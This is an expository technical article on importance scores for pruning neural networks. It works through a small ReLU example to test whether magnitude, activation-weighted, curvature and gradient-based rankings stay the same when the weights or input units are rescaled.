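# Magnitude and attribution scores for pruning neural networks: whether importance rankings survive changes of input scale and coordinates

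## What pruning can tell us about a network, and which changes should not matter

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network. Engineers prune networks to reduce their size and the computation they need, and researchers prune them to find out which parts carry out a particular task. Both usually give each part an importance score, which determines the order of removal. The simplest is a magnitude score, which is the absolute value of a weight or the norm (overall size) of a unit's weights. An attribution score estimates how much a part contributes to the network's output, or to its error, on given data.

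Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and a score can rank the network's parts differently from one set to the next. The ranking then reflects how the function is parameterized. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the pruning.

### Weights, units and ReLU

A feedforward network passes numbers from its inputs through one or more layers of hidden units to its output. Each hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In many networks that function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is the unit's activation. For one hidden layer and one output the whole computation is

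y = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ · xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the inputs, the wⱼᵢ are the incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ is its bias, vⱼ is its outgoing weight and c is a bias on the output. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

Pruning can remove single weights, whole hidden units or larger components, such as the attention heads that move information between words in a language model. The kept set is what remains after pruning to a given budget.

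### Pruning to save computation

If the aim is a network that needs less memory and compute, the importance ranking matters only through its effect on final accuracy, and that effect may be small. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) pruned language models of up to 72 billion parameters, keeping two of every four neighbouring weights. On Qwen-2.5-7B, magnitude pruning left an average accuracy of 41.2% over seven standard tasks. SparseGPT, which uses data both to choose which weights to keep and to correct them, left 60.8%. Wagner and colleagues then adapted the remaining weights, one block of the network at a time, to bring each block's activations close to those of the unpruned model. After this step the two accuracies were 61.5% and 61.6%. On a model of 0.5 billion parameters, however, magnitude pruning still trailed, at 39.3% against 42.9%.

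Choosing units to prune at random can work as well as ranking them by a score. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) removed hidden units from the last block of DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier with an accuracy of 84.6%, and then trained the pruned network for ten more passes over the data. All six ways of choosing the units ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy. The highest accuracy, 85.3%, came from keeping a random quarter of the units. Each figure comes from one run, and random pruning had reduced accuracy only slightly even before the extra training, so this layer evidently had spare capacity. An engineer can be content with that result, but the experiment could hardly have distinguished a good ranking from a bad one, and accuracy after retraining is weak evidence that a score identifies the parts that matter.

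### Pruning to find the parts that carry a behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm inside a trained network, often by looking for a circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the computation behind a behaviour, meaning a few units and the connections between them. *MechRL* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher picks a behaviour, data that elicit it and a measure of how strongly the model shows it, decides what counts as a part, and then removes parts for as long as the model still shows the behaviour by that measure.

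A circuit found by pruning has to be faithful. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) calls a circuit faithful "if the model still performs the behavior when activations outside it are replaced". Arora and colleagues measure this by fixing every unit outside the circuit at its average activation and calculating how much of the performance remains, on a scale where 0 is the performance with every unit fixed and 1 is the performance of the intact model.

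*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete example. The researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. One task was to predict whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. They pruned a model to the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that still did this well, freezing each deleted part at its mean activation. Twelve parts and nine connections remained. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. When the researchers deleted only the parts in their circuits and left the rest of each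 network intact, performance collapsed.

Small circuits are worth the effort because a circuit's size limits how thoroughly anyone can check it. A circuit of 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, as *Circuit Condensation* points out, and a researcher could in principle test each one. That would be impossible for a circuit of 400 connections, which has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets.

When researchers prune a network to understand it, the set of parts they keep is the finding. Gao and colleagues chose this set by training an on-off switch for each part, and other researchers rank parts by a score, but both claim that only the kept parts carry out the computation. If an equivalent set of weights led to a different kept set, the researcher would have two incompatible accounts of one computation, while an engineer compressing the network would lose nothing as long as the accuracy held. Asiaee makes the related point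 that compression and interpretation involve much the same operation on the network and differ mainly in how the result is judged.

### One small network, written four ways

A network with two hidden units and no biases is enough to show the problem:

y = 0.1·ReLU(2·x1) + 3·ReLU(1·x2)

The inputs x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Since the inputs are never negative, both ReLUs pass their arguments through unchanged, and the network computes 0.2·x1 + 3·x2. Over the data, unit 1 changes the output by up to 0.2 and unit 2 by up to 3, fifteen times as much. This is version A, and the other three versions compute the same thing.

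Version B applies a hidden-unit rescaling to unit 2, multiplying its incoming weight by 0.05 (from 1 to 0.05) and dividing its outgoing weight by 0.05 (from 3 to 60). If the unit had a bias, that would also have to be multiplied by 0.05. The output stays the same because ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z) for every positive a, so 60·ReLU(0.05·x2) = 60 × 0.05 × ReLU(x2) = 3·ReLU(x2).

Version C changes the units of an input. If x2 is a length in metres, version C uses millimetres instead, so the input becomes x2′ = 1,000·x2, and divides the weight on that input by 1,000. Unit 2 then contributes 3 × 0.001 × 1,000·x2, which is still 3·x2.

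Version D shifts the origin of x1, like moving the zero point on a thermometer's scale. The network receives x1′ = x1 − 10, and unit 1 gains a bias of 20 to compensate. Since 2·(x1 − 10) + 20 = 2·x1, the unit still contributes 0.2·x1.

At the test point x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.5 the arithmetic is as follows.

| Version | Formula | Unit 1 adds | Unit 2 adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1·ReLU(2·x1) + 3·ReLU(1·x2) | 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.68 |
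| B | 0.1·ReLU(2·x1) + 60·ReLU(0.05·x2) | 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 | 60 × 0.025 = 1.5 | 1.68 |
| C | 0.1·ReLU(2·x1) + 3·ReLU(0.001·x2′), with x2′ = 500 | 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.68 |
| D | 0.1·ReLU(2·x1′ + 20) + 3·ReLU(1·x2), with x1′ = −9.1 | 0.1 × (−18.2 + 20) = 0.18 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.68 |

All of these changes preserve the network's function, meaning that it gives the same output for every corresponding input. Standardising an input, a routine step that subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation, combines the changes in C and D. The rescaling in B works in networks of any depth. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule, which assigns each hidden unit a positive factor, then multiplies each weight by the factor of the unit it enters and divides it by the factor of the unit it leaves. Because the factors can be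 any positive numbers, every ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent versions.

The nonlinearity determines which changes to the weights leave a network's function intact. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) note that the weights of a tanh unit, whose activation follows an S-shaped curve, can only be flipped in sign, while those of a ReLU unit can be rescaled by any positive factor. Reordering the units of a layer is harmless in both kinds of network. They also cite a proof that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, except in a degenerate case where two units switch on at the same boundary.

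Rotating a layer's hidden coordinates means describing its activations along new axes, each a mixture of the old units, and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match. This preserves the network's function only where no unit-by-unit nonlinearity lies between the adjusted weights. Parts of the transformer, the architecture of most language models, meet this condition.

### Why a change of data range is different

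Now suppose that x2 always lies between 0 and 0.01, while the weights are still those of version A. Unit 2 can then change the output by at most 0.03, while unit 1 can still change it by up to 0.2. Unit 1 matters almost seven times as much on these data, so a good ranking should put it first.

The change of data range differs from version C, although both change the numbers arriving at unit 2 by a constant factor. Version C measures the same objects in millimetres and corrects the weight, so every object gets the same output as before. The change of data range keeps the metres and the weight but uses different objects, none longer than a centimetre. A score that depends only on the weights stays the same under this change.

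Which networks count as equivalent also depends on the data. If we add a third unit to the example that computes ReLU(x1 − 5), it never switches on for inputs between 0 and 1, so its outgoing weight could be 0 or 1,000 without changing the network's outputs on those inputs. Zhao and colleagues distinguish symmetries that hold for every possible input from those that hold only on a particular set or distribution of inputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a similar freedom in the first layer, where one can change the weights freely along any direction in which the data have no component. A ranking meant to describe the network's computation on particular data should ignore these differences too. If the data later include x1 = 6, the third unit switches on and its score should change.

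### The principle and a reservation

The principle is that networks computing the same function on the same data should get the same importance ranking. Asiaee applies this to pruning by requiring that functionally identical ReLU networks lead to the same reduced network, and tests several scores against it by rescaling the networks' units. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave an earlier version in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, for dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Their axiom of Implementation Invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks whose outputs agree on all inputs. They reason that training may reach either of two equivalent sets of weights, depending on where it starts, and that the starting point should not affect the explanation.

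Other measurements made on weights have the same problem. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) argues against the idea that a network generalises well when its error changes little under small changes to the weights, because rescaling alters that sensitivity without changing the function. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) labels the space of parameters "what we end up analyzing" and the space of functions "what we want to analyze".

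The axiom is harder to apply to hidden units than to inputs. Two equivalent networks have the same inputs, so their input attributions are directly comparable, but their hidden units need not correspond. The units do correspond in versions A to D, and if someone reorders them, the scores can be reordered to match. But if unit 2 is replaced with two copies of itself, each with an outgoing weight of 1.5, the function is unchanged, yet each copy contributes half of what unit 2 did. It is not an error for the scores to reflect this. The principle therefore applies to changes that preserve the function and leave each part with a recognisable counterpart.

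The main reservation is that some coordinates may be meaningful in themselves. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the architecture singles out the individual units as axes, rather than mixtures of them. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They found that circuits made of activations directly after the nonlinearity were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the same layers' outputs, which have passed through one more linear map. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

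de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested more directly whether the axes matter, in 12 language models. They paired each unit of one model with the best-matching unit of another and compared the responses of the two to sentences that had played no part in the pairing. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. That is a small drop, but it appeared in every pair of models, and a similar one appeared when they matched units to human brain responses. The models' own axes also fell short of the best rotation the researchers could find, hence the "partially" of the title.

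This evidence suggests that not every rotation is just a change of notation, but it gives no reason for a ranking to differ between versions A and B, where each unit keeps its axis and only the scale along that axis changes.

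## Ranking weights by magnitude

Magnitude scores take no data and almost no time to compute, and researchers still use them as the baseline for new pruning methods. Han, Pool, Tran and Dally set out the standard procedure in 2015.

### Train, prune, retrain

Han and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Train the full network as usual.
2. Set every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold to zero. Each layer has its own threshold, a chosen multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights.
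3. Retrain the surviving weights from their current values, while the deleted ones stay at zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, removing more weights each time.

They also delete any unit that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing weights, since the input can no longer affect the output through it.

In this way they cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million. Neither network lost accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes another experiment in which they penalised large weights during training so that more weights would be small enough to prune. Penalising the absolute values gave the better network straight after pruning, but penalising the squares gave the better one after retraining.

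The survey also reports a 2016 objection that pruning by magnitude can delete a weight too early, because a weight that is dispensable now may become important once others are removed. A method that could restore deleted connections reduced the number of weights in AlexNet by a factor of more than 17, compared with 9 for the original procedure.

### Why small weights are often safe to remove

One justification looks at a single layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Lookahead*, point out that deleting weights changes the layer's output by at most

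√(sum of the squares of the deleted weights) × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the layer's input. For a given number of deletions, choosing the smallest weights keeps this limit as low as possible. But the limit describes the worst case, and it covers only one layer.

*Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2024) traces a related argument to LeCun and colleagues. Training reduces the loss, a measure of error, until the network is near a minimum, where the loss resembles the bottom of a bowl. Deleting small weights moves the network only a short distance from the bottom. This argument justifies ranking weights by size only if the bowl is about equally steep in the direction of every weight.

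Training also tends to keep the sizes of weights comparable. One reason is weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights of norm p and outgoing weights of norm q. Rescaling the unit by a factor a leaves the network's function alone but changes the unit's share of the penalty to

a²p² + q²/a²

This is smallest when a² = q/p, and both norms then equal √(pq). *PathProx* (2022) proves that every ReLU unit has equal incoming and outgoing norms wherever the penalised loss is at its minimum, and *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls this the neural balance theorem. For unit 2 of the example network, the balanced weights are both √3 (about 1.73), and the penalty is 6, compared with 10 in version A and about 3,600 in version B. Training with weight decay would therefore move a network away from version B.

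Gradient descent has a similar effect even without a penalty. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that the difference between a unit's squared incoming norm and its squared outgoing norm stays constant when training uses infinitely small steps. If all the weights start small, the difference therefore stays small. The theorem does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately and are the usual choice for language models.

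The starting weights therefore affect how well magnitude pruning works. *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning* (Li, Sattar and colleagues, 2020) examined ReLU networks whose two layers of weights began training at different scales. In some settings, a group of weights became more important for accuracy even as they shrank, and magnitude pruning failed badly.

Retraining can repair many of the mistakes that remain, as Wagner and colleagues showed on Qwen-2.5-7B. On Qwen-2.5-72B, adapting the surviving weights raised the accuracy after magnitude pruning from 51.1% to 69.0%, compared with 69.9% for Wanda, a score that also uses data. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a language model that barely worked after being pruned to half its size, but matched the other pruned models after retraining on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

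Magnitude can do much worse without retraining. *SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) tested this by removing 75% of the parameters of ResNet-56, an image classifier with 93.5% accuracy. Ranking units by the norm of their weights reduced accuracy to 42.4%. Multiplying that norm by the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the network is to the unit's weights, reduced it only to 92.4%.

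### What a weight's size leaves out

A weight's effect on the output depends on the weights before and after it, not only on its own magnitude. In the example network, a unit contributes the product of its input, its incoming weight and its outgoing weight. Park and colleagues note that if a unit's outgoing weight is extremely large, deleting even a small incoming weight can change the output a great deal.

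The four versions of the example network show the consequences.

| Version | Unit 1: incoming, outgoing | Unit 2: incoming, outgoing | Smallest weight | Largest change in output on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0.1 | 1, 3 | 0.1, in unit 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2, 0.1 | 0.05, 60 | 0.05, in unit 2 | 3 |
| C | 2, 0.1 | 0.001, 3 | 0.001, in unit 2 | 3 |
| D | 2, 0.1 | 1, 3 | 0.1, in unit 1 | 0.2 |

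Suppose a researcher deletes the smallest weight and then, like Han and colleagues, deletes any unit that has become disconnected. In version A this removes unit 1 and leaves 3·x2, which is most of the function. In versions B and C it removes unit 2 and leaves 0.2·x1. Retraining cannot recover the lost term, because x2 no longer reaches the output. Although A and B compute the same function before pruning, they have no units in common afterward.

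Version D gives the same ranking as version A because shifting the input origin changes only the biases and leaves the weights the same. This depends on the usual practice of leaving biases out of the ranking, since version D has a bias of 20 that version A does not have.

A stable ranking can still be a bad one. If the researcher instead keeps the two largest weights in a single cut, unit 1's incoming weight and unit 2's outgoing weight remain in all four versions. No path then connects an input to the output, so the network always returns zero. Scoring whole units by the norm of their incoming weights is no better here, since unit 1 comes first in all four versions.

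Balancing each unit, as weight decay would, solves part of the problem. In version A, both weights of unit 1 become √0.2, or about 0.45, and both weights of unit 2 become about 1.73. Pruning to two weights now keeps both weights of unit 2. Version B gives the same four weights. But in version C, the balanced weights of unit 2 are √0.003, or about 0.05, so pruning keeps unit 1 instead. This happens because balancing removes the effect of rescaling hidden units but not the effect of changing an input's unit of measurement.

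### Correcting for the units of an input

Ko, Oehmcke and Gieseke (2019), in *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks*, illustrate how a change of units can reverse a magnitude ranking. Their example is a model with two inputs, whose weights are 10 and 0.1, so the first input seems more important. If the second input is a length and its unit changes from metres to kilometres, its values shrink by a factor of 1,000. Its weight has to grow to 100 to compensate, which makes it the larger of the two.

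Li and colleagues prove a general version for linear models trained on unlimited data. Multiplying an input by a constant divides its squared weight by the square of that constant, but deleting the weight still increases the loss by the same amount.

The remedy that Ko and colleagues propose comes from statistics. The Wald test judges whether an estimated quantity differs from zero by dividing it by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Their score for a weight w is

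τ = |w| / (λ + σ)

where σ is the uncertainty of the weight and λ is a number that the user chooses. If λ is zero, converting metres to kilometres multiplies both w and σ by 1,000, and the factor cancels. If λ is very large, the ranking is the same as for plain magnitude.

Ko and colleagues call the score scale-invariant, but when only one input is rescaled, this is exactly true only if λ is zero. They recommend setting λ in proportion to the standard deviation of all the weights in the layer. Rescaling then leaves the score unchanged if it multiplies every weight in the layer by the same factor, but not if it changes only one. In their example, if each weight has an uncertainty of a tenth of its size and λ is a tenth of the layer's standard deviation, the scores in metres are about 6.7 for the first input and 0.2 for the second. In kilometres they are about 1.8 and 6.9, so the ranking still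 reverses.

The cancellation also requires σ to change by the same factor as the weight. Ko and colleagues estimate σ either by training many copies of the network on resampled data or, with much less computation, from how much the weight fluctuates during the last 200 steps of training. Converting a finished network and its recorded training history to new units scales the fluctuations correctly, but retraining in the new units may not, because the gradients also change.

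In experiments on four image datasets, the version that needs less compute gave higher accuracy than plain magnitude after retraining in 33 of 39 comparisons. None of these experiments tested whether the ranking stays the same when the units of a network are changed. The score also doesn't measure what a researcher usually wants to know, which is how much a weight affects the output. With enough data, training can determine a weight very precisely even if its effect on the output is tiny, and such a weight would score highly.

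Standardising the inputs is a simpler remedy. Each input in the example network has a standard deviation of 0.289, so in standardised units the incoming weights of version A become 0.58 and 0.29. Versions C and D give the same two weights, because standardising removes an input's unit of measurement and origin. Version B's weights still differ because its hidden unit has a different scale. In deeper networks, standardising the inputs puts only the first layer's inputs on a common scale.

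Standardising the inputs before training may change the function the network learns, unlike standardising them afterwards and adjusting the weights of the trained network to match. Li and colleagues show that when a linear model has more weights than training examples, the scale of the inputs can determine which solution training reaches.

### Wanda: multiplying a weight by the size of its input

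Within large language models, differences of scale arise without anyone changing the units. A few hidden activations are about 100 times larger than typical ones, and deleting them severely damages the model's predictions. A small weight on such an activation can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. This led Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, to propose Wanda, whose name stands for "weights and activations". The score of the weight from input j to unit i is

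Sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| · ‖xⱼ‖

where ‖xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over a sample of text. The square of the score equals the total squared change in unit i's weighted sum if one deletes that weight and no other. It takes no account of correlations between inputs, which SparseGPT does include.

Wanda compares each weight only with the others that enter the same unit, and removes the same share of weights from every unit. Sun and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-7B by removing half the weights and measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Magnitude pruning raised perplexity from 5.68 to 17.29, while Wanda raised it to 7.26 and SparseGPT to 7.22. Wanda used a sample of 128 passages of text, but even with a single passage the perplexity was 7.66.

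Much of the gap depends on which weights are compared. When Sun and colleagues ranked weights by plain magnitude but compared only weights on the same input, perplexity fell from 17.29 to 8.86. Wanda gave the same result under this rule because its scores for weights on the same input all include the same factor, ‖xⱼ‖. The worst errors of magnitude pruning evidently came from comparing weights on inputs of very different sizes.

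Changing the units in which an input is measured does not change Wanda's scores. In version C the input x2 is 1,000 times larger and its weight 1,000 times smaller, so their product is the same as in version A. Rescaling a hidden unit does not change which weights Wanda keeps either. Multiplying all the incoming weights of a ReLU unit by a positive number multiplies their scores by that number, so their order within the unit stays the same. In the next layer, the unit's activation is multiplied by the same number that its outgoing weights are divided by, so those scores do not change. This argument holds only if weights are ranked within each unit rather than across a whole layer.

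A shift of origin does change the score, because it alters the input's mean, and an input's mean square over the sample equals the square of its mean plus its variance. In version A the input x1 has a root mean square of 0.58, while in version D the shifted input lies between −10 and −9 and has a root mean square of 9.50. With the norm expressed as a root mean square, the score of unit 1's incoming weight rises from 1.15 to 19.0.

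Each hidden unit in the example has only one incoming weight, so Wanda cannot rank weights within a unit there. In a unit that computes 1·x1 + 3·x2, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the weights score 0.58 and 1.73, and Wanda would delete the weight on x1. If the unit receives x1 − 10 instead of x1 and has a bias of 10 to compensate, the first score rises to 9.50, and Wanda would delete the weight on x2.

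The score in the second case reflects a real error. Deleting the weight on the shifted input leaves the bias of 10 in place, so the unit's sum would be too high by between 9 and 10. Wanda measures the error from setting a weight to zero, which depends on where the input's zero lies. If the deleted input's average contribution were also added to the bias, the typical error would be the weight times the input's standard deviation. A score based on the standard deviation would be 0.29 for the weight on x1 and 0.87 for the weight on x2, wherever the origin was.

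Wanda compares weights only within each unit, so every unit loses the same share of its incoming weights, however little it contributes to the output. This is a drawback for interpretation because Wanda cannot be used to identify which units matter.

### Taking the layer and its neighbours into account

The per-layer thresholds that Han and colleagues used protect a ranking from the rescaling of whole layers. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing all those in the next by 10 leaves the order within each layer unchanged. The thresholds don't protect the ranking when units in the same layer are rescaled by different factors. In the example network, keeping the larger weight in each layer produces the disconnected network that always returns zero.

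*Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) introduced LAMP, a score for deciding how many weights to prune from each layer. As *Layer-adaptive Structured Pruning Guided by Latency* (2023) explains, the score measures a weight relative to those left in its layer after all smaller ones have been removed. It is the square of the weight divided by the sum of the squares of that weight and all larger ones in the layer. In version A, unit 2's incoming weight scores 0.2 and unit 1's outgoing weight scores about 0.001, so pruning correctly removes unit 1's outgoing weight first. It removes the same weight first in version B. In version C, unit 2's incoming weight has the lowest score, and removing it first changes the output by up to 3. The largest weight in each layer always scores 1, so pruning to two weights again disconnects the network in every version.

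Lookahead pruning addresses the missing combination directly. Park and colleagues multiply each weight by the norms of the weights it connects to:

score = |w| × (norm of the weights entering the unit w comes from) × (norm of the weights leaving the unit w goes to)

The example uses 1 for the missing factor at the edges of the network, where there is no further layer. In version A, both weights of unit 1 then score 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and both weights of unit 2 score 1 × 3 = 3. These scores are the most each unit can add to the output. Versions B and D give the same scores. In version B, for example, the weights of unit 2 score 0.05 × 60 = 3.

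Park and colleagues trained a network without nonlinearities on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and kept 1.28% of its weights. Before retraining, the network was 92.3% accurate when pruned with Lookahead and 71.9% accurate when pruned by magnitude. In a ReLU network with four hidden layers, Lookahead could remove 80% of the weights before accuracy fell by one percentage point, compared with 70% for magnitude pruning. Lookahead also gave higher accuracy after retraining, with the largest gap when very few weights remained.

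With more than one hidden layer, rescaling some hidden units changes the scores. Rescaling a unit at either end of a weight leaves that weight's score unchanged because the factors cancel. But the norms also include weights that connect to units one step further away. Rescaling one of those units changes the norm, and nothing else in the score changes to compensate. Gonon and colleagues avoid this by basing a weight's score on complete paths through the network.

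Lookahead also fails on version C, where unit 2's weights score only 0.001 × 3 = 0.003, because the score uses no data and so doesn't account for the size of the inputs. Standardising the inputs first corrects this. In all four versions, both weights of unit 1 then score 0.058 and both weights of unit 2 score 0.87. The ratio between these scores is 15, the same as the ratio between the two units' effects on the output.

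## Scoring by gradients, curvature and relevance

Lookahead combines each weight with its neighbours, but it ranks version C correctly only with standardised inputs. A gradient depends on both the neighbours and the inputs. It measures how fast the output or the loss changes as one weight changes, while the data and the other weights stay fixed. One backward pass gives the gradients of all the network's weights, and many attribution scores start from them.

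### Weight times gradient

Let L be the output or the loss, w a weight, g the gradient of L with respect to w, and h the second derivative, or curvature. Pruning moves the weight from w to zero. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point, estimates the effect:

change in L ≈ −w·g + ½·h·w²

The first-order score is |w·g|, the absolute value of the first term. The gradient g is the effect per unit change in the weight, and pruning changes the weight by its full size, so the score multiplies g by w.

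SNIP, which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr introduced in 2019, applies this score to a network before training. It divides each weight's score by the total for the network, which does not change the ranking. For a whole unit, the corresponding score is the unit's activation times the gradient with respect to that activation.

Hidden-unit rescaling does not affect weight times gradient. If it multiplies a weight by a, the new weight is w′ = a·w. With the other weights adjusted to match, L depends on w′ only through w = w′/a, so the chain rule gives g′ = g/a. Then

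w′·g′ = (a·w)·(g/a) = w·g

The raw gradient, however, is multiplied by 1/a. The same proof applies to outgoing weights, with 1/a in place of a, and to changes of input units.

The table below gives the numbers for the example network at the test point, with the output as L. Each cell gives the incoming weight first and the outgoing weight second.

| Version | Unit 1: gradients | Unit 1: weight × gradient | Unit 2: gradients | Unit 2: weight × gradient |
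|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09, 1.8 | 0.18, 0.18 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| B | 0.09, 1.8 | 0.18, 0.18 | 30, 0.025 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| C | 0.09, 1.8 | 0.18, 0.18 | 1,500, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Weight times gradient gives exactly how much the output falls when one weight is deleted, because the output depends linearly on each weight while its unit is on. The raw gradient does badly even in version A, where unit 1's outgoing weight has the largest gradient. In versions B and C, the largest gradient belongs to unit 2. In version D, the weight-times-gradient score of unit 1's incoming weight rises to 1.82, because deleting that weight leaves the bias of 20 in place. Activation times gradient still gives 0.18 for the unit as a whole.

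### Curvature and Optimal Brain Damage

Training stops near a minimum, where the average gradient of the loss is close to zero for every weight. When L is the loss, averaging the first-order term w·g over the training data therefore gives scores close to zero, whatever the weights do. One remedy is to take the absolute value of w·g for each example before averaging, and another is to use the second-order term of the expansion.

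LeCun, Denker and Solla took the second approach in 1989 with Optimal Brain Damage. The score of weight i is

½ · hᵢᵢ · wᵢ²

where hᵢᵢ is an entry on the diagonal of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. In terms of the bowl-shaped loss that justified magnitude pruning, hᵢᵢ measures how steeply the bowl curves along one weight. The score ignores the Hessian's off-diagonal entries, which describe how two weights affect the loss together.

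If the example network fits its data perfectly and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the data, each of unit 1's weights scores 0.0067 and each of unit 2's weights scores 1.5. Deleting any one of these weights increases the loss by the amount of its score. Unit 2's weights score 225 times as high as unit 1's because unit 2's effect on the output is 15 times as large and the loss depends on the square of that effect.

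Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 successor, uses the whole Hessian H. It scores each weight by wᵢ² / (2·[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) and, when it deletes one, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. SparseGPT applies a similar idea to one layer at a time.

Gonon and colleagues could find no published proof that Optimal Brain Damage is invariant to rescaling, so they supplied one. Let θ be the list of all weights and D a diagonal matrix that multiplies each weight by its rescaling factor λᵢ. Since rescaling preserves the function, ℓ(θ) = ℓ(Dθ) for every θ, where ℓ is the loss. Differentiating once and then again gives

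∇ℓ(θ) = D · ∇ℓ(Dθ)

H(θ) = D · H(Dθ) · D

On the diagonal, hᵢᵢ(θ) = λᵢ² · hᵢᵢ(Dθ). Rescaling therefore divides a weight's curvature by λᵢ² and multiplies the squared weight by λᵢ², so the score stays the same. The inverse Hessian scales in the opposite way, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon score is also invariant.

Practical estimates of the score can lose this property. Computing the full Hessian of a large network would be far too expensive, so a common shortcut uses a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. Multiplying H by v costs little more than computing a gradient, and multiplying the result by v entry by entry gives an estimate of the diagonal. With a single random vector, the estimated score is

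½ · wᵢ² · (hᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vᵢ·vⱼ·hᵢⱼ)

The sum is an error term that averages to zero over many random vectors but can be large for any one of them. Rescaling multiplies each term's contribution to the score by λᵢ/λⱼ, so the error depends on how the network is parameterized. Gonon and colleagues observed that the estimates changed under rescaling in all their experiments.

The error can reverse a ranking. If all four entries of v happen to have the same sign, the example network gets these scores:

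| Weight | Exact score, A and B | One-vector estimate, A | One-vector estimate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, incoming | 0.0067 | 0.34 | 3.14 |
| Unit 1, outgoing | 0.0067 | 0.017 | 0.16 |
| Unit 2, incoming | 1.5 | 2.79 | 1.54 |
| Unit 2, outgoing | 1.5 | 8.36 | 1,849 |

Keeping the two highest-scoring weights preserves unit 2 in version A, but in version B it keeps one weight from each unit, which disconnects the network. Averaging over many random vectors can reduce the error, but a network with very uneven scales will need more of them.

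### How far raw gradients can mislead

Some pruning methods rank parts of a network by gradient size alone. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) studied such rankings in transformers. An attention head determines which words to draw information from by multiplying a query, computed from one word, by a key, computed from another. Multiplying a head's query weights by a positive number c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every product the same, but it divides the gradients of the query weights by c and multiplies those of the key weights by c.

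The head's raw score S is the norm of both sets of gradients together. If p and q are the squared norms of the original query and key gradients, then after rescaling

S² = p/c² + q·c²

The smallest possible value of S² is 2√(pq), and S has no upper limit. Kim's theorem follows from this. To rank the heads in any desired order, we can assign them increasing scores in that order, all above the largest of the heads' minimum scores, and solve the equation for each head's c. The network still computes the same function. The theorem requires that both gradients are nonzero and that each head can be rescaled independently. In models where several heads share the same keys, it applies to the groups of heads that share them.

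The calculation is the same for ReLU units. At the test point, rescaling can give unit 1 of the example network any raw score of 0.57 or more and unit 2 any raw score of 1.22 or more, so either unit can rank first.

Kim applied the construction to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, in the layer whose query-key gradients had given the most inconsistent rankings in other tests. Scales between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of the layer's 12 heads. The outputs changed only by rounding error, at most 0.000008, and no prediction changed. None of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three, but the top three by measured effect on the output, found by removing one head at a time, remained the same.

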